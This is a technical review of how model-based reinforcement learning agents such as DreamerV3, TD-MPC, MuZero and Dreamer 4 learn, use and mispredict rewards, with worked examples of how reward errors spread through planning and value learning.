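Gaussian and uniform smoothing led to faster learning and better final performance on RoboDesk, Hand and Earthmoving. In RoboDesk, plain DreamerV3 got stuck after the first subtask, and its reward model did not reliably detect when the second was complete. In Earthmoving, plain DreamerV3 often dropped the rocks outside the truck. Smoothing made little difference on seven standard control tasks and six Atari games, where rewards are easier to predict. It also helped two other methods, TD-MPC and MBPO, on the Hand task, although MBPO needed 100 demonstration episodes from a trained DreamerV3 agent to get started. Lee and colleagues ran the main experiments with three random seeds, which is enough to reveal a large effect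 but too few to rank the kinds of smoothing that performed similarly.

Lee and colleagues also tested two other explanations for the missed rewards. The first was that the training batches contain too few examples of them. They changed the sampling on RoboDesk so that, half the time, the model trained on a sequence containing a sparse reward. The agent did better than plain DreamerV3 but learned more slowly than with smoothing, so the shortage of examples seems to be only part of the problem. This method also requires the designer to know in advance which rewards to oversample. The second explanation was that the reward model was too small. Enlarging it from four layers of 768 units to six layers of 1,280 made almost no difference.

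### Crafter: better detection, lower scores

The agents reached 19 of Crafter's 22 achievements at least once, and the reward model detected 15 of these 19 more often with smoothing than without. However, the comparison is biased towards smoothing because the two models had different detection thresholds. Plain DreamerV3 had to predict more than half of the original reward at the exact step, or more than 0.5. DreamSmooth had to predict more than half of the smoothed reward. Gaussian smoothing reduces a reward of 1 to a peak of about 0.133, so a prediction of 0.07 would be enough. A plain model that predicted 0.3 at each of three neighbouring steps would count as having missed the reward.

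Despite the better detection, the agent with Gaussian or uniform smoothing scored lower than plain DreamerV3. Lee and colleagues suspected that the cause was false positives, where the model predicts a reward that doesn't come. For example, an agent standing next to a diamond might collect predicted rewards for being about to mine it without ever mining it.

To test this, Lee and colleagues compared versions of uniform smoothing that used only past rewards, only future rewards, or both. Using only past rewards scored highest, and using only future rewards scored lowest. The reward models that had to predict future rewards also produced more false positives in the episodes they plotted. This fits their explanation well, although they did not vary the number of false positives independently of the smoothing. For a game with many small rewards, smoothing over past rewards alone looks like the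 safer choice.

### Predicting a sum of rewards

The model can also predict the sum of rewards over several steps, which makes the exact timing of each reward less important. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced this idea, called the value prefix, in EfficientZero, an agent that builds on MuZero.

The ten-step example shows why predicting the running total after each step could help. The correct totals are 0 for the first four steps and 1 for the other six. If the model predicts the reward one step late, only the total at step 5 is wrong, and the squared error is 1. If it predicts zero throughout, six totals are wrong, and the squared error is 6. A planner loses little when the model predicts totals, because planners compare plans by their total reward and rarely need to know exactly when a reward arrives.

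The value prefix leaves the stored rewards unchanged, so it can't alter the task. But a running total depends on every step since the start of the plan, so the model can't work it out from a single latent state and needs some memory of the earlier steps.

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* includes an ablation that removed one of three components at a time: the value prefix, a loss that keeps predicted latent states consistent with real ones, and a correction for data from older policies. The full agent outperformed every reduced version. The value prefix mattered in some games with sparse rewards, such as Pong, while the researchers saw less need for it in games with frequent rewards, such as Qbert. These examples support the explanation, but a few of the benchmark's 26 games are not a systematic test of how the benefit depends on reward sparsity.

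### Balancing the reward loss against the image loss

When a reward model shares its encoder with an image predictor and both losses have the same weight, training mostly improves the image predictions. *HarmonyDream* (Ma, Wu et al., 2023) found that the reward loss in DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, was about a hundred times smaller than the image loss. The image loss adds up the errors for all 12,288 numbers in an image, while the reward is one number.

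Ma and colleagues weighted the reward loss by 1, 10 or 100 on three tasks with a simulated robot arm, and found that a suitable weight made the agent learn considerably faster. On one task, lifting a lever, they also trained agents on the same 250,000 recorded steps, so that differences in exploration could not affect the result. With a weight of 1, the model wrongly linked the lever's movement to the arm's and predicted incorrect rewards in an episode where the arm failed to lift the lever. A weight of 100 corrected these predictions.

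The best weight depends on the task, so HarmonyDream adjusts it during training. For the image, reward and dynamics losses L, it learns a positive number σ for each and minimises the sum of

L/σ + log(1 + σ)

If the second term were log σ, the best σ would equal the average loss, and every scaled loss would equal 1. But a loss of 0.0001 would have a weight of 10,000, which could make training unstable. With log(1 + σ), the weight is only about 100. For an image loss of 100 and a reward loss of 1, the scaled losses are 0.99 and 0.62, so they now have a similar influence on the encoder.

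In five runs per task, HarmonyDream reached success rates above 75% on Push and 90% on Assembly, two difficult robot-arm tasks where DreamerV2 learned no useful policy. It also improved DreamerV3. The two-hot reward loss is larger than a squared-error loss, but Ma and colleagues found that it was still about a hundred times smaller than the image loss on RLBench, another set of robot tasks.

These results do not show that balancing the losses solves the sparse-reward problem. The RLBench and Minecraft tests used dense rewards, which give the agent feedback at most steps. In Crafter, where Lee and colleagues found that DreamerV3 missed most of the sparse rewards, HarmonyDream helped only marginally, so an oversized image loss is probably not the main reason for the missed rewards there. It is more likely to be the cause when the object that matters is small or the background is distracting.

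### Reward models in systems from 2025 and 2026

The two-hot loss remains in use. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), the *Nature* paper on DreamerV3, keeps it for the reward predictor. The reproduction of Dreamer 4 uses 255 bins from −10 to 10 on the symlog scale, enough for rewards up to about 22,000, and its reward head predicts eight steps at a time. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works with DreamerV3 and two related models that use other kinds of network for the transition model. All three models predict the reward from the latent state and train the reward head together with image reconstruction.

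*WoVR* (2026) trains robot policies inside a world model that generates video, and its reward models take the generated images as input. For sparse rewards, a classifier estimates the probability that the next image shows a completed task, and the agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 based on that estimate. For dense rewards, a model built on Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, takes four consecutive frames and a description of the task and classifies progress into one of 11 levels. Some levels are rarer in the training data, so the researchers rebalanced the samples, which is similar to the oversampling that Lee and colleagues tried.

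*DreamerV3-XP* (2025) also changes which data the model trains on. It prioritises trajectories with high returns, poorly reconstructed images or large errors in the value function. The researchers report faster learning, particularly with sparse rewards, but they also added an exploration bonus, and the overall result does not show how much each change contributed. Hafner and colleagues had already found that prioritising data improved DreamerV3, but left it out to keep the implementation simple.

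Dense rewards available during development can help an agent that will later have only sparse ones. *Driving Beyond Privilege* (2025) trains a teacher agent with dense rewards in a driving simulator, then trains a student with sparse rewards and pushes the student's latent states towards the teacher's. The student can then learn to represent features of the road that its own rewards rarely reflect.

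*Optimistic World Models* (2026) addresses an earlier problem, which is that the agent may never encounter the reward. Smoothing and rebalancing can't help at that stage because the training data do not yet contain any rewards. The method adds a term to the transition model's loss that makes transitions towards higher rewards more likely in imagined trajectories, which encourages the agent to try them. The researchers report large improvements on several sparse-reward tasks, with no change to the network architecture.

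## How does planning use the predicted rewards?

To choose an action, an agent must combine the predicted rewards of many imagined steps and account for rewards that would come after the last one. PlaNet and TD-MPC, a later agent for continuous control, search over action sequences every time they act. MuZero searches a tree of possible moves. The Dreamer agents plan only during training, by practising on imagined trajectories.

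### The cross-entropy method in PlaNet

PlaNet refines its plans over ten rounds with a procedure called the cross-entropy method. It keeps a normal distribution for each of the 12 actions in a plan. One decision takes these steps:

1. Set the mean of every distribution to 0 and the variance to 1.
2. Draw 1,000 sequences from these distributions.
3. Run each sequence through the transition model, starting from the present latent state. R̂ enters here: it predicts a reward for every imagined state, and the sum of these rewards is the score of the sequence.
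4. Keep the 100 sequences with the highest scores, and reset the means and spreads to match them.
5. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 4, execute the mean of the first action.

When the next image arrives, the agent resets the mean to 0 and the variance to 1. Hafner and colleagues chose this reset to keep the planner from getting stuck near its previous plan.

Step 4 uses only the ranking of the sequences, so doubling every predicted reward would leave the same 100 sequences and the same plan. But if a prediction error puts a bad sequence in the top 100, the distributions shift towards it and the next round contains more sequences like it.

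PlaNet did better on all six of its tasks than a version that executed the best of 1,000 random action sequences. Some of the gain may come from trying more sequences, since PlaNet's cross-entropy method evaluates 10,000 over ten rounds.

The length of the plan also affects the score. On the cheetah running task, PlaNet repeats each action four times, so its 12-action plans cover 48 simulator steps. Hafner and colleagues varied the planner's settings on this task while using the true simulator, and the score ranged from 132 to 837. Plans of six actions were too short, about eight worked best, and much longer ones did worse because there were too many possible sequences to search. Lengthening the plan is therefore a poor way to account for distant rewards, even when every reward is correct. PlaNet ignores anything that happens after its twelfth action, and Hafner and colleagues suggested learning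 a value function to estimate the later rewards.

### A value at the end of the plan

Hansen, Wang and Su (2022), in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control*, introduced TD-MPC, which does this. It plans only five actions ahead and adds a learned value for everything that follows:

score = R̂(ẑ₀, a₀) + γ R̂(ẑ₁, a₁) + … + γ⁴ R̂(ẑ₄, a₄) + γ⁵ Q(ẑ₅, a₅)

Here the value function Q(z, a) is the expected return from taking action a in latent state z and following the policy afterwards. The first five terms come from R̂ and the last from Q.

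TD-MPC plans with model predictive path integral control, a relative of the cross-entropy method. On most tasks it runs six rounds per decision. In each round, it draws 512 action sequences from normal distributions, adds about 5% more from a learned policy, and keeps the best 64. Each decision uses about 16,000 predicted rewards, compared with PlaNet's 120,000. For each new decision, the planner starts from its previous solution, moved forward by one step.

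It also weights the surviving sequences by the exponential of their scores. If the weighting parameter is 1, a sequence that scores 2 points more than another has about 7.4 times its weight. The size of a reward error therefore affects the plan, whereas in PlaNet only the ranking of the sequences does.

The reward model plays no direct part in training Q. For each recorded step, the loss is

value loss = ( Q(zᵢ, aᵢ) − [ rᵢ + γ Q′(zᵢ₊₁, π(zᵢ₊₁)) ] )²

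where rᵢ is the reward the environment really gave, and Q′ is a slowly updated copy of Q. However, TD-MPC encodes only the first observation of each training sequence, and the transition model predicts the later latent states. Q therefore learns from real rewards but partly in imagined states. The reward loss also trains the encoder and the transition model, which Q relies on.

For comparison, Hansen and colleagues ran a planner with the true simulator and no learned components. It worked well on running and walking but failed on tasks with sparse rewards. Its rewards were exact, so it probably failed because they lay beyond its ten-step horizon. It also tried fewer sequences than TD-MPC, which may have contributed.

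*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) kept the same kind of score for plans and the real reward in the value loss, and it made training more stable. It trains five value functions and uses the lower estimate from two chosen at random as the target. The multi-task version gives the reward model a learned vector that identifies the task, so the same network can predict different rewards for the same movement. On a set of 80 tasks, an agent with 317 million parameters averaged 70.6 out of 100, compared with 16.0 for one with a million.

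### A three-step return in the corridor

In the five-cell corridor, three-move plans from cell 1 cannot reach the goal, so all eight of them score −2.71 even with correct rewards. Adding a value for the last cell solves this. If the agent always moves right, cells 1 to 4 have values of 4.58, 6.2, 8 and 10. Moving right three times from cell 1 ends in cell 4 and scores

−1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × 10 = 4.58

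which is more than any other plan.

Suppose the agent is now in cell 2 and the reward model has one wrong prediction, a reward of 3 for moving left, where the real reward is −1. The value function is still correct.

| Plan | Last cell | Value there | Score, all rewards right | Score, one reward wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, right, right | 5 (end) | 0 | 6.20 | 6.20 |
| left, right, right | 3 | 8 | 3.12 | 7.12 |
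| left, right, left | 1 | 4.58 | 0.63 | 7.87 |

With the right rewards, the agent moves right. With the wrong one, it moves left, and the best plan collects the false reward twice.

The correct value function makes this mistake more likely. Any prediction above 2.08 sends the agent left, compared with 3.92 without the value at the end. The value function takes into account that the agent can still reach the goal after a detour, so the detour lowers the score less and a smaller error can make it look worthwhile.

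### Tree search in MuZero

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe a search for problems with a limited set of actions. MuZero builds a tree whose root is the present latent state and whose branches are actions. It grows the tree one state at a time, and each such step is called a simulation:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the root, follow the action with the highest total of its average value so far and a bonus. In a short search the bonus is about 1.25 × P × √(visits to all actions here) / (1 + visits to this action), where P is the probability that the policy network gives the action.
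2. **Expansion.** At an action the search has not tried, predict the next latent state. R̂ enters here: it predicts the reward for the action, and the search stores this number on the branch. The networks also predict a value v and a policy for the new state.
3. **Backup.** Go back along the path and update the average value of every action on it.

If the new state is l moves from the root, the estimated return from the state k moves from the root is

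Gₖ = r̂ₖ₊₁ + γ r̂ₖ₊₂ + … + γˡ⁻ᵏ⁻¹ r̂ₗ + γˡ⁻ᵏ vₗ

where each r̂ is a stored reward prediction. For a path of three moves, G₀ is the same calculation as in the corridor table. The search averages these estimates over all the simulations that pass through an action. After the last simulation, it chooses an action according to how often it visited each one.

On Atari, MuZero runs 50 simulations per search, and each simulation predicts at most one new reward. It therefore chooses an action using about 50 predicted rewards, so each prediction matters more than in PlaNet. Every simulation through a branch reuses its stored reward, so averaging over simulations does not reduce an error in that reward, and an error near the root can affect most of the search.

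A very large error in a predicted reward also shrinks the differences between other actions' rescaled values. Before adding the exploration bonus, MuZero rescales values to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in the tree. Suppose two actions have values of 1 and 2, the lowest and highest so far. If a false reward then gives a third action a value of 101, the rescaled difference between the first two shrinks from 1 to 0.01.

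In board games, there are no rewards before the end of the game and the discount factor is 1, so the reward terms drop out of the backup formula and Gₖ is just the predicted value vₗ. MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero, which was given the rules, at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. These results are evidence for the learned values and policies, but they provide almost no evidence about learned rewards. Atari is the relevant test because its games give points during play.

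On Atari, the value function learns from both kinds of reward. Its target is the sum of the next n real rewards plus the search's own estimate of the value after them:

target = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿ νₜ₊ₙ

The search value ν contains predicted rewards, so errors in those predictions can still affect the value function. With MuZero's discount factor of 0.997, a search value ten steps ahead would keep about 97% of its weight.

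Longer searches helped MuZero much less on Atari than in Go. In Go, it kept improving when given up to 100 times the search time it had in training. On Atari, its scores levelled off at about 100 simulations, and it played well even when it followed the policy network alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model is less accurate on Atari. This is plausible, but the experiment does not show whether the rewards, the values or the transitions were inaccurate.

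### Training a policy in imagination

The Dreamer agents use predicted rewards to train two networks, an actor (the policy) and a critic (a value function). According to *MuDreamer* (2024), the original Dreamer learned its behaviour from sequences predicted by the world model, DreamerV2 adapted the method to Atari with discrete latent states, and DreamerV3 used the same settings for very different tasks.

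DreamerV3 starts each imagined trajectory from a latent state in its recorded experience. The actor chooses actions and the transition model predicts what follows, over a horizon of 16 steps. R̂ enters here, with a predicted reward for every step. The agent then works backwards from the end to compute the λ-return:

Gₜ = r̂ₜ + γ cₜ [ (1 − λ) V(ẑₜ₊₁) + λ Gₜ₊₁ ]

At the last state, G is the critic's value. As in the corridor example, r̂ₜ is the reward for moving from state t to state t + 1. The factor cₜ is the predicted "continue" flag.

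The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead the return uses predicted rewards before relying on the critic's value. With λ = 0, the return is one predicted reward plus the critic's value for the next state. With λ = 1, it is the sum of all the predicted rewards plus the critic's value at the end, as in the corridor table. For values of λ between 0 and 1, a predicted reward k steps ahead has a weight of (γλ)ᵏ as long as the episode continues.

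The critic learns to predict the λ-return from each imagined state. The actor learns from the advantage, which is the λ-return minus the critic's prediction. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Hafner and colleagues divide the advantage by the spread of returns when that spread is greater than 1, and add a small bonus for keeping the actions varied.

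In the corridor, cell 2 has a value of 6.2. With λ = 1 and the correct rewards, the plan left, right, right from that cell has an advantage of 3.12 − 6.2 = −3.08, so the actor becomes less likely to move left. The wrong reward raises the advantage to 7.12 − 6.2 = 0.92, which makes the actor more likely to move left.

DreamerV3 trains its critic partly on real rewards. The critic's loss includes imagined trajectories, with a weight of 1, and recorded trajectories, with a weight of 0.3. Hafner and colleagues added the recorded trajectories for environments where rewards are hard to predict. The actor learns only from imagined trajectories.

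### Dreamer 4 and the Minecraft diamonds

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 to mine diamonds in Minecraft without any interaction with the real environment. They used 2,541 hours of play that OpenAI had collected from contractors for its earlier VPT agent. Mining diamonds takes an experienced human player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

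The researchers used the dataset's existing annotations of game events to define 20 tasks, each with a sparse reward of 0 or 1, so nobody scored the recordings by hand. The reward model takes the task as an input, so the same moment can earn a reward under one task but not another. When the trained agent plays, it follows a fixed list of tasks that lead step by step towards the diamond.

Training has three phases. First, the world model learns to predict the video. Next, the agent learns to imitate the players' actions, and the reward model learns to predict the task rewards. Finally, the policy improves by reinforcement learning on imagined trajectories, while the transition and reward models stay fixed. The value function learns from λ-returns, as in DreamerV3, but all the rewards in those returns are predicted.

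The policy update uses only the sign of the advantage, unlike DreamerV3's, so a false advantage of 0.92 has the same direct effect on the policy as one of 50. The value function still learns the full size of the error, and later advantages depend on the value function. Another term in the loss keeps the policy close to the one that imitates the players.

Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes, each in a new random world. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent built on the vision-language model Gemma 3 and trained by imitation on the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11%. The VPT agent mostly got no further than making sticks, although it had learned from about 100 times as much data.

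The clearest evidence that the predicted rewards help comes from comparing Dreamer 4 with the same agent before the third phase. Practice in imagination raised the success rates and shortened the time to each milestone, with larger gains for harder items. The diamond result is less certain, because a rate of 0.7% is about seven episodes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.4%.

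### How far a reward error spreads

The methods differ in whether predicted rewards also shape the value function:

| Agent | Where R̂ enters | Rewards that train the value function |
|---|---|---|
| PlaNet | The whole score of each plan | No value function |
| TD-MPC, TD-MPC2 | The first few steps of each plan's score | Real rewards |
| MuZero on Atari | The backup in the search tree | Real rewards for n steps, then the search value |
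| DreamerV3 | The returns that train the actor and critic | Mostly predicted rewards, some real ones |
| Dreamer 4 | The returns that train the policy and value function | Predicted rewards only |

In TD-MPC, a wrong reward prediction affects only plans that reach it within a few steps. In the corridor example, the model predicts a reward of 3 for moving left from cell 2. A planner that looks three moves ahead and has a correct value function goes the wrong way in cell 2. But in cell 3 it heads for the goal, because that plan scores 8 and the best plan that collects the false reward scores 5.41.

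A value function that learns only from predicted rewards carries the error further. In imagination, the agent can move left from cell 2 for a reward of 3, step back for −1, and repeat this forever. The value of cell 2 then satisfies

V = 3 − 0.9 + 0.81 V

which gives 11.05 instead of 6.2. Moving left from cell 3 is now worth −1 + 0.9 × 11.05 = 8.95, more than the 8 for going to the goal. The policy therefore turns back in cell 3 as well, and in the real corridor it would receive −1 at every step.

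An error in the reward model also lasts longer in Dreamer than in PlaNet. PlaNet recomputes its scores each time it plans, so correcting the reward model corrects the next plan. Dreamer's actor and critic have already trained on the wrong rewards, so they need further training on new imagined trajectories. Dreamer 4 collects no new experience that could reveal the error.

Learning values from real rewards gives less protection when the reward model misses a reward. Suppose the reward model predicts −1 for the move into the goal, but TD-MPC's value function is correct. In cell 4, moving right scores −1 and ends the episode. The plan left, right, left ends in cell 3 and scores −2.71 + 0.729 × 8 = 3.12. The agent turns away from the goal each time it reaches cell 4, because the planner counts the goal's reward only through the value function, when the goal lies beyond the end of the plan. This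 may be why the reward smoothing of Lee and colleagues also helped TD-MPC on the simulated-hand task.

If a critic learned only from such predictions, no cell's value would reflect the goal. DreamerV3's critic can learn about a missed reward from recorded trajectories, so the actor can then learn to approach the goal, although the imagined return for the final move would still be wrong.

### Which methods lead in 2025 and 2026

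The best choice depends on the kind of action. For continuous control, such as moving a robot's joints, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents of the mid-2020s, but says that reliability in deployment and transfer between tasks remain open problems. DreamerV3 covers a wider range of tasks. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes it as strong across Atari, continuous control and Minecraft.

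In 2023, Hansen and colleagues compared TD-MPC2, which they had developed, with DreamerV3 on four sets of continuous control tasks. The sets contained 104 tasks in total, and the comparison used three random seeds. TD-MPC2 did better in every set. DreamerV3 was sometimes unstable on a simulated dog with 38 action dimensions and struggled to lift and stack objects. On ten tasks with camera images, the two performed about equally. Hansen and colleagues also acknowledged that DreamerV3 had strong results in Atari and Minecraft, where the actions are discrete, and that extending TD-MPC2 to discrete actions was an open problem.

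Dreamer 4 has the best result on the offline diamond task but was not tested as an agent on the continuous control or Atari benchmarks. MuZero set a record on Atari in 2019, with a median score of about 20 times the human level after 20 billion frames. A more data-efficient version of MuZero scored about seven times the human level in the benchmark's smaller setting of 200 million frames.

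## Is it enough to predict rewards, or must the model predict states too?

MuZero plays Atari from images but does not learn to predict them. Its training loss covers rewards, values and policies, and no term compares a predicted latent state with the next screen. DreamerV3, in contrast, reconstructs each image from its latent state. In MuZero, learning to predict rewards therefore helps determine what the latent state contains, as well as providing the rewards used to score plans.

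### The argument for reward alone

A planner that scores plans by adding up predicted rewards uses no other output of the model. If the model predicts the correct rewards for every possible sequence of actions, the planner computes the same scores as it would with the real environment and picks the same plan, even if the model's latent states don't correspond to anything real.

*Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert and Littman, 2019) illustrates this with a three-by-three grid. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and it receives a reward of 1 for entering the right-hand column and 0 otherwise. The latent model has only three states, one for each column. Suppose the agent starts in the left column and moves right, down and right. In the grid, it receives rewards of 0, 0 and 1. The latent model predicts the same rewards,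 because the first move leads to the middle column's state, the move down leaves that state unchanged, and the last move leads to the right column's state. The predicted rewards match the real ones for every starting cell and every sequence of actions, although the latent state does not contain the agent's row.

Lehnert and Littman call such a representation reward-predictive. If φ(s) is the latent state for s, the definition requires functions g₁, g₂, … such that

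E[ rₜ | s, a₁, …, aₜ ] = gₜ( φ(s), a₁, …, aₜ )

for every state, every t and every sequence of actions. A value-predictive representation has to meet a weaker condition, since it only needs to support the values of one particular policy.

Predicting only the next reward is not enough. In another of their examples, three states form a chain with a single action, and the only reward is 1, for staying in the third state. The next reward is 0 in both of the first two states, so a model that predicts only the next reward could merge them. Half of the recorded moves out of the merged state would then lead back to it, and half would lead to the third state. The real reward sequence from the first state is 0, 0, 1, but the merged model predicts 0, 0.5, 0.75.

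Havens, Nagarajan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Latent State Spaces for Planning through Reward Prediction*, also bound how much reward a planner can lose because of small prediction errors. Suppose the root-mean-square error of the discounted rewards is at most ε for every plan of H steps. Each plan's total predicted reward is then wrong by at most Hε. The planner can overrate its chosen plan by this much and underrate the best plan by the same amount, so it loses at most 2Hε in total discounted reward. The published bound is smaller, 2ε√H, but the proof appears to be wrong because it treats the sum of the errors as no larger than the square root of the sum of their squares. For example, four errors of 0.1 add up to 0.4, while that square root is 0.2.

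In the five-cell corridor, the best three-move plan from cell 2 scores 6.20 and all the others score −2.71. The agent therefore finds the goal whenever ε is below 8.91/6, or about 1.48. However, this guarantee requires the error bound ε to hold for every possible plan, and training only reduces the average error on the sequences in the agent's record.

### Value equivalence

Many planners add a value at the end of the plan, so their models must get values right as well as rewards. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a definition that covers both. For a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, the Bellman update is

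T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

Under this definition, a model can leave out any difference between next states that does not affect these functions. In the three-by-three grid, if every function depends only on the column, a model that confuses up with down is value equivalent to the true one.

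It can even allow wrong rewards. In the corridor, the real update for moving right from cell 2 is −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2. A model that predicts a reward of −2.8 and a jump to cell 4, which has a value of 10, gives the same update. Requiring the updates to match for the function that is zero everywhere as well would rule this out, because that update is just the reward. In practice, MuZero and the experiments by Grimm and colleagues avoid the problem by training the reward model on observed rewards.

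The more policies and functions the sets contain, the less a model can leave out. A transition model for the three-by-three grid has 288 free probabilities, 8 for each of the 36 pairs of state and action. If the set of policies includes one for each of the four actions, Grimm and colleagues' upper bound on the number that remain free is 9 × (36 − 4k), where k is the number of independent functions. The bound is 216 for three functions and 0 for nine, which leaves only the true model.

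This freedom is most useful when the model is too small to represent everything. Grimm and colleagues limited the capacity of their transition models and trained them either to predict next states (maximum likelihood) or to match Bellman updates (value equivalence). They tested the resulting policies on three small tasks, which were navigating four rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. The value-equivalent models did better throughout, especially when capacity was most limited.

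### Three models that do not predict observations

*The Predictron* (Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2016) took the idea furthest. Its model steps through a series of abstract states, adds up an internal reward from each, and adds a value at the end. Training compares only this combined estimate with the real return. A single internal step may stand for many real ones, and an internal reward need not match any reward from the environment, so the Predictron has no reward model in the usual sense.

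To stop the model from specialising in a single task, Silver and colleagues trained it on many made-up rewards at once. For a simulated game of pool, these covered events such as collisions and balls entering pockets, giving 280 value functions. They then used the predictions to choose among 256 opening shots. Over 50 episodes, the chosen shots pocketed 27 balls, compared with 10 for an equally deep conventional network. However, the Predictron cannot plan a series of actions because its model has no action input.

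*Value Prediction Network* (Oh, Singh and Lee, 2017) added actions and tied each step of the model to a step in the environment. Given a latent state and an action, its network predicts the reward, the discount, the next latent state and that state's value. The loss compares the predicted rewards and values with real rewards and estimated returns over several steps.

*Value Prediction Network* compares its model with a network that predicts the next observation, on a maze task where the agent has 20 steps to collect as many goals as possible. When everything moved predictably, the two performed almost equally, with average rewards of 9.29 for the value prediction network and 9.30 for the observation predictor. When the goals moved at random and actions sometimes repeated, the value prediction network scored 8.11. The observation predictor scored 7.55, about the same as an agent that always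 goes to the nearest goal, and it tended to output an average of the possible next images. This is a weakness of deterministic predictors, and a model that can represent several possible images, such as DreamerV3, may avoid it.

Havens and colleagues dropped the value function too. Their encoder, transition model and reward model learn only from the squared error of the predicted rewards over several steps, and a planner similar to PlaNet's then searches for the highest total over 12 steps. They tested the method on the task of swinging up a pendulum while other pendulums, which had no effect on the reward, moved at random in view. All the latent models learned from the same 20,000 steps. The average returns were as follows, with higher (less negative) numbers being better:

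| Pendulums in view | Trained on rewards only | Trained to predict the state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −138 | −138 |
| 2 | −164 | −452 |
| 5 | −166 | −858 |
| 15 | −185 | −922 |

With 15 pendulums, the model-free algorithm Soft Actor-Critic reached −158, but it used a million steps. After 500 episodes of a similar test with running cheetahs, the reward-only model scored 503 with one cheetah and 501 with five.

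The pendulum comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of reward prediction. Havens and colleagues kept the latent state at three numbers throughout, which is enough to describe one pendulum but not fifteen. A state predictor with a larger latent state might have performed much better. The pendulum task also gives informative rewards at every step, and Havens and colleagues left sparse rewards for later work.

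### What one reward leaves out

A single number per step gives the model little to learn from, especially before the agent has found any reward. Suppose the agent in the corridor has never reached cell 5, so every reward in its record is −1. A model with one latent state that always predicts −1 then fits every recorded sequence perfectly, however many steps the loss covers. When the first +10 arrives, this model still has to learn to tell the cells apart, whereas a model that also predicts the next cell has already learned the layout and only has to learn where the reward is. *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* found that models trained on rewards alone scored lower than models that also predicted images.

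The reward a model learns to predict also limits which tasks the model can be used for. If the reward in the three-by-three grid moves to the top row, the three latent states cannot predict it because they do not distinguish the rows. They would still work for a reward in the left column. A model that predicts states can in principle be reused for new tasks, as Chua and colleagues pointed out, and *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) recommends keeping the dynamics separate from the reward for this reason.

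Training a model on many rewards narrows the gap between predicting rewards and predicting states, because a model that predicts enough different rewards must also represent the states. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) notes that different transition models can produce identical values, but proves that the values for a suitable collection of goals and reward functions determine the transitions uniquely. Grimm and colleagues similarly showed that a large enough set of functions rules out every model except the true one.

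### Testing MuZero's model on unfamiliar plans

Even for a single task, a planner needs correct scores for plans the agent has not tried. He, Moerland and colleagues (2024), in *What Model Does MuZero Learn?*, tested whether MuZero's model provides them. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart) and a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a given sequence of h actions, they measured

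error = | Σ γᵏ rₜ₊ₖ − Σ γᵏ r̂ₜ₊ₖ |

where both sums run from k = 0 to h − 1. The first contains the real rewards and the second contains the model's predictions, so the measure tests the reward model and the transition model together, without the value network.

For the agent's own behaviour, the errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew towards the longest horizons tested (10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, 5 in Breakout). He and colleagues then scored every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole and 4 in the other two. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the error. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also made large errors when evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps were too few for the policies' rewards to differ.

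These errors limited how much planning could help. He and colleagues replaced the value network with random continuations inside the model and ran the tree search with and without the learned policy to guide it. Without the policy, the search worked to some extent in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the policy, planning improved on the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by less than when the same search used the true environment. In Breakout, it did not beat the policy network.

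The failure in Lunar Lander is partly due to the difficulty of the test, since the continuations could run up to 128 steps and the model was trained to predict only 10. But this doesn't explain the errors on sequences of four actions, which are a serious problem for a planner meant to improve on the agent's current behaviour. He and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training with a more informative loss, such as image reconstruction, might help the model generalise better from limited data.

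### When the observations are full of distractions

Predicting everything also has a drawback, because much of what a camera records is irrelevant to the task. *Segment to Focus* (2026) shows this for models that infer actions from video. With an ordinary reconstruction loss, the model reproduced a distracting background video and camera shake in accurate detail. When the loss covered only the part of the image containing the agent, the model predicted the agent sharply and blurred the rest.

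Models that predict latent states instead of images can have similar trouble. Li, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Dueling World Models*, found that when a scene contains motion the agent does not control, the predictions for different actions can become indistinguishable even as the training loss improves, so a planner can't choose between them. Their remedy, which does not use rewards, is to subtract the average prediction over all actions. This cancels whatever the actions have in common and leaves the part the agent can influence. It works less well if the distractions move in step with the agent's actions. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) also avoids relying on rewards, and uses a task description to select the relevant objects before modelling their motion. Its planning held up as distractions increased, while that of the other world models declined.

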